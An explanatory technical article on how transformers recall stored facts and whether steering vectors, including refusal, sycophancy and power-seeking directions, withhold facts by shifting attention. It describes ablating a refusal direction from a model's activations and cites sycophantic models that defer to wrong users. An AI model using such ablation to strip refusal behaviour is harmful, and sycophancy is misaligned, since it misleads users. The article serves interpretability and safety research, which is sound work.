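# Compliance vectors in language models: how a steering direction can shift attention and keep a model from stating facts it has stored

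## How a language model recalls a fact and how a steering vector changes it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Training on large amounts of writing stores many facts in its weights, the fixed numbers that determine its output. A model that completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", with no hint in the prompt, is drawing on a stored fact (also called parametric knowledge). A model may still fail to state a fact it has stored, because it may decline the question, agree with a user who is wrong, or repeat a false passage in the prompt.

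A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's internal activations while it runs, to change its behaviour without changing its weights. Some steering vectors make a model more or less compliant, and some of these also stop it from stating facts it would otherwise state. One possible explanation is that the vector disrupts attention, the part of the network that carries information from one word to another, so the fact is still stored in the weights but no longer reaches the place where the answer forms. To judge this explanation, we need to know how a model normally recalls a fact and which steps an added vector can affect.

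### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat what happens next as a running sum. Each token has its own vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its output back in. If h is the residual stream at one token, then for layer l

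hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

where a is the output of the layer's attention heads and m the output of its MLP. In small models h has a few hundred dimensions, in large ones tens of thousands. Whatever one layer writes stays in the stream for later layers to read, unless one of them cancels it.

Attention heads are the only components that move information between tokens. For every token, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it takes the dot product of i's query with the key of each token up to and including i. It divides the dot products by a constant and applies the softmax function, which turns them into attention weights that are positive and sum to one. The head then uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream at token i.

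Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head does two independent jobs. Its queries and keys (the QK circuit) determine which tokens it reads from, and its value and output matrices (the OV circuit) determine what it copies from them. Researchers can record a head's attention weights in one run and hold them fixed in a second, so that only the copied content varies.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately, so it moves no information between tokens. Before each attention or MLP step, the model normalises the residual stream by rescaling it to a standard size. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream at the final token into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

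### One fact on its way to the answer

To recall which sport Michael Jordan played, a language model must first combine "Michael" and "Jordan", because many other people have one of those names. Researchers at Google DeepMind traced how this happens in Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. They used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gives the correct sport a probability above 50%.

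In the first two layers, attention heads copy the first name onto the surname token. The stream there then holds both names, but the sport can't yet be read from it. Over the next five layers (2 to 6, counting from zero), the MLPs convert the pair of names into a representation of the athlete, from which a linear formula can recover the sport. At layer 16, a single head, L16H20, attends from the last token of the prompt to the surname and carries the sport to the last token. Several later heads also contribute, largely by reading what L16H20 has written at the surname.

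The evidence for the middle step comes from a probe, which is a small classifier (often just a weighted sum) that reads a property from a model's activations. A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The DeepMind team avoided this weakness by building their probe from L16H20's own OV weights instead of training one. When the probe replaced everything from layer 16 onwards, it gave the right sport for 98% of the athletes, and at layer 6 it already scored about 90%. It did almost as well when the model saw only the name. The lookup seems to happen whenever the name appears, whether or not anyone has asked about sport, so a vector added at layer 10, for example, comes too late to interfere with most of it.

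Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, had found much the same route in GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts per model and many kinds of fact. They blocked the last token from attending to chosen parts of the prompt, over a window of layers, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced that probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt reduced it by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers. So the relation ("plays the sport of") reaches the last token before the information about the subject does.

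They used the logit lens to see what the subject token contains in the meantime. This method applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer's activations, as if the network ended there, and lists the top-scoring words. For Joe Montana in GPT-J, the list includes "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". The method is approximate, and less accurate in early layers, but the share of the top fifty words related to the subject clearly rose, to close to half in the later layers. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2 reduced that share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for the attention layers.

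Even then, the answer is only one of many words encoded at the subject token. When an attention layer extracted the answer, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average at the subject token and first in that layer's output. Geva and colleagues observed such an extraction in 68% of GPT-2's prompts. The heads responsible, called attribute-extraction heads, move a fact about a named entity to the position where the answer forms. Some attention heads also store facts themselves, in addition to moving facts stored in MLPs. In 30% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, some head had the link between subject and answer in its own parameters.

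A model can recall a fact correctly even if no single attention head picks out the right answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) distinguishes heads that attend to the subject, heads that attend to the relation, and mixed heads that do both. Subject heads may promote attributes that are irrelevant to the question, and relation heads don't favour the correct answer over other possible answers. When asked which sport a player is known for, the model answers "basketball" because the heads' combined contributions favour it. A vector that weakens only the subject heads would therefore probably leave the model still inclined to name a sport, but possibly the wrong one.

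Researchers mostly use activation patching to identify which components matter. They run the model on two prompts, copy selected activations from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes to match. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) patched activations in Gemma 2 from prompts about entities the model recognised into prompts about entities it did not. They found a similar circuit, in which attention heads L18H5 and L20H3 of the 2-billion-parameter version extract attributes of players, films, songs and cities.

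More recent patching work complicates this picture considerably. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers must process the entity's tokens for the model to answer correctly, using 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. First they froze the entity's activations at successive layers to find the earliest one after which no further processing was needed, on average around layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen. Then they fed activations from a different entity (Bill Gates in place of Angela Merkel, for instance) into as many of the intervening layers as they could without losing the correct answer.

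Usually several layers remained, forming a chain that often had gaps. When the search could run deeper into the network, it found a second chain for the same fact in 80.1% of cases for Llama and 82.7% for Qwen. These second chains were longer and finished much later, near layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. When the later layers received only the final output of the main chain, with the earlier steps overwritten, the answer was restored in just over half of Llama's cases. Some of the necessary information evidently leaves the entity's tokens before the chain is complete.

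Hochman and colleagues note that their search was greedy and so probably missed other routes. They also cannot say whether a model uses the deeper chains when no one intervenes. Still, their result matters for anyone who disables one route and sees the fact disappear or reappear, because if a model can recall a fact by two routes, disabling one reveals little about whether the fact is still stored.

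### Building a steering vector

Researchers have tried to control generated text by altering a model's activations since at least 2020, according to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). Early methods needed an auxiliary classifier and an optimisation step. By 2023 researchers had found that subtracting one set of activations from another was often enough. Turner and colleagues took the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts and added it to other runs, though only in GPT-2-XL and with uneven success. Li and colleagues shifted the activations of selected attention heads towards truthful answers, and Zou and colleagues looked for directions that represented honesty and emotions.

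Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair of prompts with hundreds. Each pair is the same two-option question, ending once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other letter. The steering vector s is the average difference in the residual stream at that letter, in one chosen layer:

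s = (mean of h with the behaviour) − (mean of h without it)

The examples don't have to come in pairs. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations at every layer and at each template token after the instruction, and kept the difference vector that worked best on held-out examples.

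There are two standard ways to use the result. Adding it gives

h′ = h + αs

where α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Ablating it removes whatever part of h lies along the vector. With ŝ for s scaled to length one,

h′ = h − (h · ŝ)ŝ

Arditi and colleagues add a direction at a single layer but ablate it at every layer, because a later layer could otherwise write it back. The two operations also provide different tests of whether a direction controls a behaviour. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), adding the direction should bring on the behaviour, and ablating it should suppress the behaviour.

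Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that two examples with the behaviour have activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), and two without it have (1, 3) and (3, 1). The means are (5, 6) and (2, 2), and their difference is s = (3, 4). Dividing s by its length, 5, gives ŝ = (0.6, 0.8). For a new activation h = (2, 1), adding s with α = 1 gives (5, 5), and with α = −1 it gives (−1, −3). For ablation, h · ŝ = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the part to remove is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). This leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with ŝ is zero.

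Ablation sets every activation's component along ŝ to 0, but inputs without the behaviour don't normally have a component of 0. In the example, the mean component is 2.8 for the group without the behaviour and 7.8 for the group with it, so ablation puts every activation below both means. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that an ablated activation is not guaranteed to be meaningful, and reports that ablation made one recurrent model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense. If a model stops stating a fact after ablation, the reason may just be that ablation damaged the model.

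We can use the same numbers to show how a vector can shift attention. Let h = (2, 1) be the activation at a name token, and let the only other token have the activation (0, 0). Suppose a head uses the activations as its keys and has the query (1, −1) at the last position, and ignore the scaling constant. The name scores 1 and the other token scores 0, so the softmax gives the name 73% of the attention. Adding s to the name token's activation lowers its score to 0 and its share of the attention to 50%. A head with the query (4, −3) would show no change, because that query is perpendicular to s.

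Steering also affects the second head, because its values come from the steered activation too, so it may copy different information from the same token. And because real models normalise the stream, adding a long vector shrinks everything else in it. The part of h perpendicular to s has length 1 before and after steering, but that is 45% of the length of (2, 1) and only 14% of the length of (5, 5). Any of these effects could keep the model from recalling a fact, but only the change in the first head is attention rerouting, a change in which tokens receive attention.

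Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few active parts from a very large set. Each part, called an SAE latent, has its own direction, often with a recognisable meaning. Raising latent j by α adds αdⱼ to the stream, where dⱼ is the latent's direction, so Ferrando and colleagues could use latents as steering vectors without averaging activations over contrasting prompts.

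Steering vectors work more reliably on average than on any given prompt, and on many inputs the standard vector pushes behaviour the wrong way. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 multiple-choice datasets and found steering more reliable where the activation differences that are averaged into the vector point the same way, and where the two groups of activations are well separated. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also links separation to reliability, across several model families.

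*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) traces this to a small part of the vector, 1% to 5% of its squared length, to which the model's output is unusually sensitive. Steering along those directions alone reversed the intended effect on 53% to 100% of inputs. Steering at high strength also makes the text itself worse. When steering lowers accuracy on average, it may therefore have had no effect on some prompts, raised accuracy on others, and left the model barely coherent on others.

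### What "compliance" refers to

Researchers use the term "compliance vector" for several quite different vectors. They compute each one as a difference in means, using whichever contrast they care about.

In safety research, compliance usually means answering instead of refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts prompts that call for non-compliance with benign ones and calls the difference a refusal direction. Each evaluation set yields its own refusal direction, and the negative of each is one kind of compliance direction.

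A second sense of compliance is agreement with the user, usually called sycophancy. A sycophantic model defers to the user's stated view instead of answering as it otherwise would. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes the standard method of finding a steering vector by contrasting a sycophantic completion with an honest completion of the same question.

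Compliance can also mean accepting what the prompt says. If a passage in the prompt says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a compliant model answers "Rome", while a model that relies on its weights answers "Paris". This kind of compliance doesn't require the user to hold an opinion, and it doesn't involve refusal.

The label "compliance" is not very informative on its own, because some papers use it in senses that don't have much to do with withholding facts. *VIAS* (2026) uses it to mean keeping to an organisation's values, such as innovation or leadership. In *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026), which concerns regulatory checks, steering moves activations towards a "compliant" cluster.

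These directions may not line up, and steering along them may not work equally well. Panickssery and colleagues built separate vectors for refusal and sycophancy, tested them on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, and measured the average probability of the answer that showed the behaviour. As the multiplier went from −1 to 0 to +1, that probability rose from 0.56 to 0.78 to 0.86 for refusal. For sycophancy, it rose from 0.56 to 0.63 and then fell to 0.60.

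A 2023 experiment suggested that a model's tendency to agree is related to its factual accuracy. The experiment used the base version of Llama 2 7B and a sycophancy vector made from 5,000 pairs of answers to opinion questions, which have no correct answer. Adding the vector at a late layer lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and subtracting it raised the score. Asked where fortune cookies come from, the model with the added vector answered China, without hedging. With the vector subtracted, it called the origin a bit of a mystery, which is closer to the truth.

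The experiment does not establish that the model had all the right answers and that the vector kept it from stating them. The model got some of the TruthfulQA questions wrong under every setting, apparently because it had never learned the answers. Another possible explanation is that the vector changes how heavily a reply depends on the earlier part of the prompt, where users describe themselves in the sycophancy data. The vector would then affect attention to context more than agreement, although TruthfulQA's questions contain no such descriptions.

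## How to tell that a model holds a fact it does not state

Before attributing a missing fact to a steering vector, a researcher has to show that the model had stored the fact. A model that has stored a fact but doesn't state it can produce the same text as a model that never learned it, so a wrong answer isn't enough to distinguish them. To tell them apart, researchers can ask again in neutral words, sample many answers, read the model's activations, change those activations, or briefly retrain the model on other facts. These methods are listed roughly from the lightest intervention to the heaviest, and the heavier ones can reveal facts that the lighter ones miss.

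### What it means to hold a fact

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) relies on the model's answers alone. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply the fact in the kind of text where it probably learned it. To test this, the researchers show the model a Wikipedia passage that stops just before the answer, and have it either finish the sentence or answer a question. The paper counts a fact as known if the model can answer four short questions without the passage, two in each direction (for example, where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club). The model passes a question only if more than half of its graded answers to that question are right.

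Across 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third. Letting such models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but not recalled, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Nobody had steered these models or told them to withhold anything. A steering experiment therefore needs an unsteered run on the same questions, or researchers may blame the vector for failures that would have happened without it.

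A much stricter definition concerns the weights themselves. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from an imaginary case. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949, and a model had learned that instead. If a procedure really removes the founding date, the weights it leaves behind should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols,

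I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ is the trained weights, U the removal procedure, Y the true answer, and I the mutual information, meaning how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Researchers can't calculate this quantity for a real model, so they have to estimate it from the model's accuracy. They also usually lack a good comparison. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) points out that the ideal one would be a second model trained from scratch on text that leaves the fact out, but training it would cost far too much.

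### Asking again

The simplest test is to remove the pressure to agree from the prompt. If a model agrees with a user who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a researcher can delete the user's opinion and ask what the capital is. If the model then reliably answers "Canberra" in its own words, it already held the fact, and something in the first prompt kept it from stating it.

Rewording a question can give a misleading result if the new wording contains a hint, as multiple-choice questions nearly always do. With four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25% by guessing. Recognising an answer is also easier than producing one. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question ran in the same direction as the source text, but 74% when it ran in reverse. When Calderon and colleagues offered a list of options, reverse questions were no harder than direct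 ones for any of their 13 models. A correct choice from a list is therefore weaker evidence than a correct free answer, though a score well above chance is still some evidence that the model holds the facts.

Sampling many answers to the same question can reveal a fact that the model's first choice does not show. To count as evidence, the right answer must come up more often than it would by guessing. A model that names sports at random will soon say "basketball", so one right answer in a hundred means little there, but one in a hundred for the name of an obscure author's spouse would be hard to explain by luck. The model may still hold a fact even if the right answer never comes up.

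### Reading the activations

A probe or the logit lens can find information that never reaches the output. A probe's success is ambiguous, however, because the probe has parameters of its own and may have learned to work out the answer from something else in the activations. The standard check comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Researchers train a second probe of the same kind on labels that they have assigned at random, so that any success must come from the probe itself, and then calculate

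selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In *Refit the Probe* (2026), for example, probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) scored at least 99.97%, while control probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, which is close to the largest gap possible. If a probe scored 90% on both the real task and the control, its accuracy would not be evidence about the model.

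Failing to detect a fact is also inconclusive, because the model may still hold it. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained probes to separate true statements from false ones in ten models, then added typos, reordered the clauses or translated the statements into French and Spanish. On the original wording of one simple dataset, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B ranked a true statement above a false one at least 96% of the time. The probes did worse as the wording moved further from ordinary training text, even though the team trained new probes on the altered statements. The decline also appeared on questions that the model answered correctly, so a probe can miss a fact that the model can state. The logit lens can miss facts too, since it only detects information that already resembles the model's output.

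The most careful comparison of what models hold with what they express is by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For one question, and one way of scoring the candidate answers,

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

They calculate K separately for three external scores, which use only the model's output probabilities, and for one internal score, which comes from a linear probe on its hidden states. The external scores are the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it. If K is clearly higher for the probe than for every external score, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

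Researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, whose answers are hard to guess. For each question, each model gave its first-choice answer and then 1,000 randomly sampled ones. Another language model judged which answers were right, and the researchers added the true answer to the list if the model had not produced it.

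One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. Of the six candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" were right and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. K is the share of these pairs in which the right answer ranks higher. When the answers were ranked by Gemma's probability of generating them, "Volvo" was above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" was above none, so K was 3/8. The probe ranked both right answers above all the wrong ones, so K was 1, even though Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples.

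The probe beat the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, but it varied by model, with 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it.

The probe probably didn't supply these facts itself. It was linear, and the researchers kept facts from the test questions out of its training data. They used the models' own first-choice answers as its examples of right answers, so a probe that had only learned to prefer likely answers would have ranked the never-sampled ones near the bottom. A more serious worry is that the added answers were real names from a database, while some of the models' wrong answers may have been invented. The probe could have partly learned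 to favour names that the model recognises. That can't explain the Volvo example, since BMW is just as real, but it might explain some of the cases involving spouses and authors.

### The white bear experiment

People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) looked for a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B, using 17 concepts and 136 contexts. One context was "Describe an arctic environment." They gave the model this context alone or with an instruction to include a white bear, not to mention one, or not to mention something unrelated, such as flowers. They trained a probe for each concept at each layer and excluded replies in which the model used the forbidden word.

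A forbidden concept was far easier to detect with a probe than one the prompt never raised. At layer 4, on the tokens associated with the concept, the probe score averaged 0.07 when the concept was absent, 0.88 when the prompt forbade it and 0.87 when the prompt asked for it. At most other layers, scores were somewhat higher when the concept was requested than when it was forbidden. On the last token of the prompt, where the reply begins, the effect of forbidding the concept peaked at layer 3 and then faded.

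Much of this signal comes from the word in the prompt. On the same concept tokens, the score was already 0.80 at layer 0, before any attention head or MLP had run, whether the prompt forbade the concept or requested it. Another version of the prompt forbade "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" without naming the bear. Averaged over all layers and tokens, the probe then scored 0.55, compared with 0.14 when the concept was absent and 0.77 when the prompt requested it. The scores fell in the same order for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. The probe was evidently detecting more than the name, though the prompt still described the animal. The experiment therefore shows that a concept introduced by the prompt stays in the activations even when the prompt forbids it, but not what happens to a fact that the model would have to recall from its weights.

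The replies themselves give weaker evidence. Replies written under the ban were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than replies to the plain prompt (0.285 versus 0.273 on a similarity scale), but replies written under an unrelated ban were even closer (0.297).

On average, the model attended only slightly less to a concept's tokens when the prompt forbade the concept (about 1.0% of attention) than when the prompt asked for it (about 1.2%). Some heads in the middle layers attended more to the tokens when the concept was forbidden. L14H4 gave them 6.8 percentage points more attention under the ban than under the request, and 5.3 points more than when the prompt banned something else, although this second comparison rests on only seven pairs. Ramnauth and Scassellati stress that the results are correlational, so the extra attention might help the model avoid the word or might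 have no effect on the reply.

### Changing the activations

Researchers have to alter a component to find out whether it matters. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) told models not to mention a word, then switched off attention heads one at a time. Some heads had been lowering the word's probability, with the strongest around layers 8 to 13. Others had been raising it, mostly in layers 12 to 17. Out of more than 1,000 heads, 15 to 20 typically accounted for at least 80% of the rise. Switching off a head disables both its QK and OV circuits, so this method can't show whether the change in attention is responsible.

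The same approach can test for a stored fact that the model doesn't state. If a researcher removes a direction, or adds its negative, and the model then answers correctly, it must have stored the answer, provided that the intervention didn't supply it. Activations copied from a run in which the model answers correctly may contain the answer. A vector averaged over many other questions can't contain this particular answer, but it can favour one kind of reply. For example, if a vector makes the model disagree with users, and a user endorses the wrong one of two options, the model will pick the right one whether or not it has stored the answer. Researchers can check for this by applying the same vector to prompts where the user is right, because a model that merely disagrees will then pick the wrong option.

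If the answer doesn't return, the researcher may have used the wrong layer or strength. The model may also carry the same information along another direction, or by a second route of the kind Hochman and colleagues found. *Refit the Probe*, subtitled "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test", makes this point.

### Retraining on other facts

The most invasive test changes the model's weights. Deeb and Roger start with a model from which a developer has tried to remove a set of facts. They split the set at random, retrain the model on one part (628 facts in their experiments), and test it on the rest (157 facts). If the model can answer questions about the test facts, those facts must have survived in the weights, because the retraining data didn't contain them. For facts from the model's initial training, retraining after current removal methods recovered 88% of the accuracy the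 model had before removal.

Retraining could itself teach the model the facts. To avoid this, Deeb and Roger chose facts that give almost no information about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. If a model had never learned any of the facts, training it on some of them should not improve its answers about the rest. For one dataset, they generated names and birth years at random and taught them to the model first, which makes it practically impossible to infer one fact from another. Their tests are multiple choice, so the model will still get some answers right by guessing.

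Retraining can also bring back facts that nobody has tried to remove. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, rewarding each correct answer to a factual question. They removed every test question that shared a fact with the training data. They looked at test questions from the Natural Questions benchmark that a model had got wrong before training and had not answered correctly in any of 128 samples. After training, the models' first-choice answers were correct for 6% to 13% of these questions.

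Yang and colleagues conclude that some of these facts were in the weights but deeply suppressed. Better guessing could explain part of the gain, since some of the benchmark's questions have only a few plausible answers. But the untrained models could usually reach the same answers within 256 attempts, which suggests that training mostly made existing answers more likely.

The training method also affects whether stored facts can be recovered. Llama 3.1 8B initially answered 30.2% of the benchmark's questions correctly. Reinforcement learning raised this to 46.4%, but ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers left it nearly unchanged at 29.5%, so a researcher who had tried only fine-tuning would have concluded that there was nothing to recover.

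### Suppression and erasure

These tests let us define suppression and erasure. A fact is suppressed if the model does not state it, but changing the prompt or activations brings it back without retraining. It is erased if it is no longer in the weights, so neither elicitation nor brief retraining on other facts brings it back.

If light retraining recovers a fact but no prompt or change to the activations does, the fact was not erased, but nobody has shown that the model could reach it before the retraining. Researchers label such cases differently. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, counts a fact as erased once no prompt, password or trigger recovers it, even if fine-tuning might. Deeb and Roger would call the same fact hidden. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) includes a level at which the knowledge is weaker but not gone, between suppressed behaviour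 and true forgetting.

The label therefore depends on which tests someone has run. One well-controlled success is enough to show that a model held a fact, but repeated failures can't prove that the fact was erased, because another prompt or training method might still recover it.

A fact can be missing from a model's activations but still stored in its weights, because activations are specific to a single run on a single prompt. When the arctic prompt left out the white bear, the probe's score was close to zero, but that doesn't show that Llama's weights no longer store what a polar bear is. Deeb and Roger make the same point about a model whose developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge. Probes found little of it, yet specially written prompts could still extract it. If a paper uses evidence from activations to report that a user's authority "erases" the correct answer, the finding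 applies to that run and not to what the model has stored.

A steering vector can't erase a fact in the sense defined here, because it doesn't change the weights. The fact is available again as soon as the researcher stops adding the vector. While the vector is active, the model may fail to retrieve the fact, retrieve it without moving it to the last token, or move it there and still give another answer a higher probability. Only the second failure would fit the idea that the vector works by disrupting attention. Researchers can't tell the three failures apart by retraining the model, since the weights are the same in each, so the useful tests for steering vectors read or change the activations during the steered run.

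## Whether a steering vector works by moving attention: two experiments

A steering vector that keeps a model from stating a fact it has stored may do so by drawing attention away from the tokens that carry the fact. Two experiments from 2026 gave results that seem to conflict on this point. In one, steering pulled attention away from the parts of the prompt that the model needed, and the model's accuracy fell sharply. In the other, researchers held every attention weight at its unsteered value, and the steering vector still worked nearly as well as before. The two teams added their vectors at different places in the network, and some short algebra explains why the location affects the results so much.

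### How a vector changes attention weights

In symbols, a head with query q gives token j, whose key is kⱼ, the score

sⱼ = ⟨q, kⱼ⟩ / √d′

where d′ is the number of entries in the query. Suppose a researcher adds a vector r to the query, with strength λ. The new score is

sⱼ + λ⟨r, kⱼ⟩ / √d′

so each token's score moves by an amount that depends on how well its key lines up with r. The softmax ignores any shift that all the tokens share. Adding c to every score multiplies every exponential by eᶜ, which cancels when the softmax divides by their sum. Only differences between keys matter. For tokens i and j, the gap between the two scores changes by

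λ⟨r, kᵢ − kⱼ⟩ / √d′

and the ratio of their attention weights is multiplied by the exponential of that number. If r is perpendicular to every difference between keys, attention stays exactly as it was.

For example, a head that scores the tokens "$15", "pizza" and "the" at 2, 1 and 0 gives them softmax weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If d′ is 4, λ is 3, and r has a dot product of −1 with the key of "$15" and 0 with the other two keys, the score of "$15" falls by 3 × 1 ÷ √4 = 1.5. The weights become 0.31, 0.51 and 0.19, so the head now reads mainly from "pizza". If r had a dot product of −1 with all three keys, every score would fall by 1.5 and the weights would not change.

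In *DISCO*, Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025) proposed steering the queries in this way. They also worked out the effect of adding the same vector to every token's key or value. Adding it to the keys has no effect, because all the scores for a given query change by the same amount. Adding it to the values also leaves the attention weights unchanged, but it shifts the head's output by exactly that vector, since the weights sum to one. Their derivation leaves out the rotation that Llama and Gemma apply to queries and keys to encode position. With rotation, the result for keys holds only if the vector is added after the keys are rotated.

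In the earlier two-dimensional example, steering cut the name's share of attention from 73% to 50% because it changed only the name token. If the other token had received the same vector, both scores would have fallen by 1, from 1 and 0 to 0 and −1, and the name would have kept its 73%. Researchers usually steer every token, so a vector that moves attention does so mainly by changing the queries. When the vector is added to the residual stream, the effects on the scores cancel only approximately, because normalisation rescales each token by a different amount.

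### Steering the queries

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, measured attention rerouting in Llama 3.1 8B. They built query vectors for power-seeking, wealth-seeking, corrigibility and truthfulness, and added them in every head of every layer. To see what this did to attention, they first ran the model unsteered and found, for each head, the smallest set of tokens that together received 80% of its attention. These focus tokens are few. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 were enough. The team then calculated

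ΔM = (attention on the focus tokens with steering) − (attention on the same tokens without it)

They measured this for every head at every step of writing a reply. With the power-seeking vector at strength 4, attention on the focus tokens fell by at least 0.10 in 31% of cases and by at least 0.25 in 10%. The measure does not capture shifts in attention among the focus tokens themselves. In the three-token example, the focus tokens would be "$15" and "pizza". Their combined share falls only from 0.91 to about 0.81, although "$15" loses more than half its weight.

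Plain query steering sharply reduced accuracy on tasks unrelated to the steered behaviour. Averaged over the four behaviours, accuracy fell from 66.3% to 34.2% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and from 75.2% to 22.5% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. The team had chosen the strength that steered each behaviour best, regardless of its effect on other tasks, so weaker steering would have reduced accuracy less.

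One GSM8K problem was to find the total Ashley should pay for a $15 pizza delivery plus a tip of one fifth. The unsteered model answered $18. With the power-seeking vector added, the model replied that it could not solve the problem because the cost of the pizza was missing. At strength 5, the steered model wrongly reported missing information in 11 of 100 replies, compared with none for the unsteered model, and accuracy fell from 75% to 53%.

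Lost attention plausibly explains the pizza reply, but it fits some of the other failures less well. In one, the model wrote that a car in the fast lane was travelling at 60 miles an hour and correctly halved this for a car in the slow lane, so it had evidently read the number. It then wrote that it didn't know the fast car's speed. In another, the model wrote that the question gave no third typing speed, when the task was to work that speed out. The 11% therefore seems to include both failures to read the prompt and failures to reason from it.

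The needle-in-a-haystack test isolates reading more cleanly. Researchers hide a value in long filler text and ask the model to find it. Luo and colleagues steered the model only towards putting its answer in quotation marks, which should not make the value harder to find. In prompts of 1,000 tokens, the query-steered model found the value 99.5% of the time. At 16,000 tokens, it found the value 72.6% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the unsteered model. The steering also weakened in long prompts, where the share of replies with quotation marks fell from 88.5% to 36.4%.

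The price of the pizza and the hidden value are both in the prompt and not stored in the model's weights, so the model can get them only by attending to the right tokens. Recalling a stored fact also requires attention, which carries the fact from the subject's tokens to the last token. A query vector could plausibly interrupt that step too, but these tests don't show that it does. ARC comes closest to testing this, since its science questions draw on stored knowledge. But a model can also get a question wrong by misreading it, and the ARC scores can't distinguish misreading from failed recall.

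### Limiting the damage

A vector added to the queries can affect the model's behaviour only by changing attention. Removing every component of r that distinguishes one key from another would therefore leave both attention and behaviour unchanged. Luo and colleagues found that removing directions that account for just 20% of the variation in the keys eliminated most of the steering effect.

Their own method, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), removes much less. They run the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary prompts and, for each head, subtract the keys of unimportant tokens from the keys of focus tokens. A few directions, u₁ to uₚ, account for most of these differences. SKOP subtracts the components of the steering vector that lie along them:

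r̃ = r − ⟨r, u₁⟩u₁ − … − ⟨r, uₚ⟩uₚ

This is the same operation as ablation, applied to the steering vector instead of the model's activations. The remaining vector can still move attention between focus tokens, but it can move little attention from them to the rest of the prompt. The team makes this correction only in the 20% of heads where r disturbs the focus tokens most.

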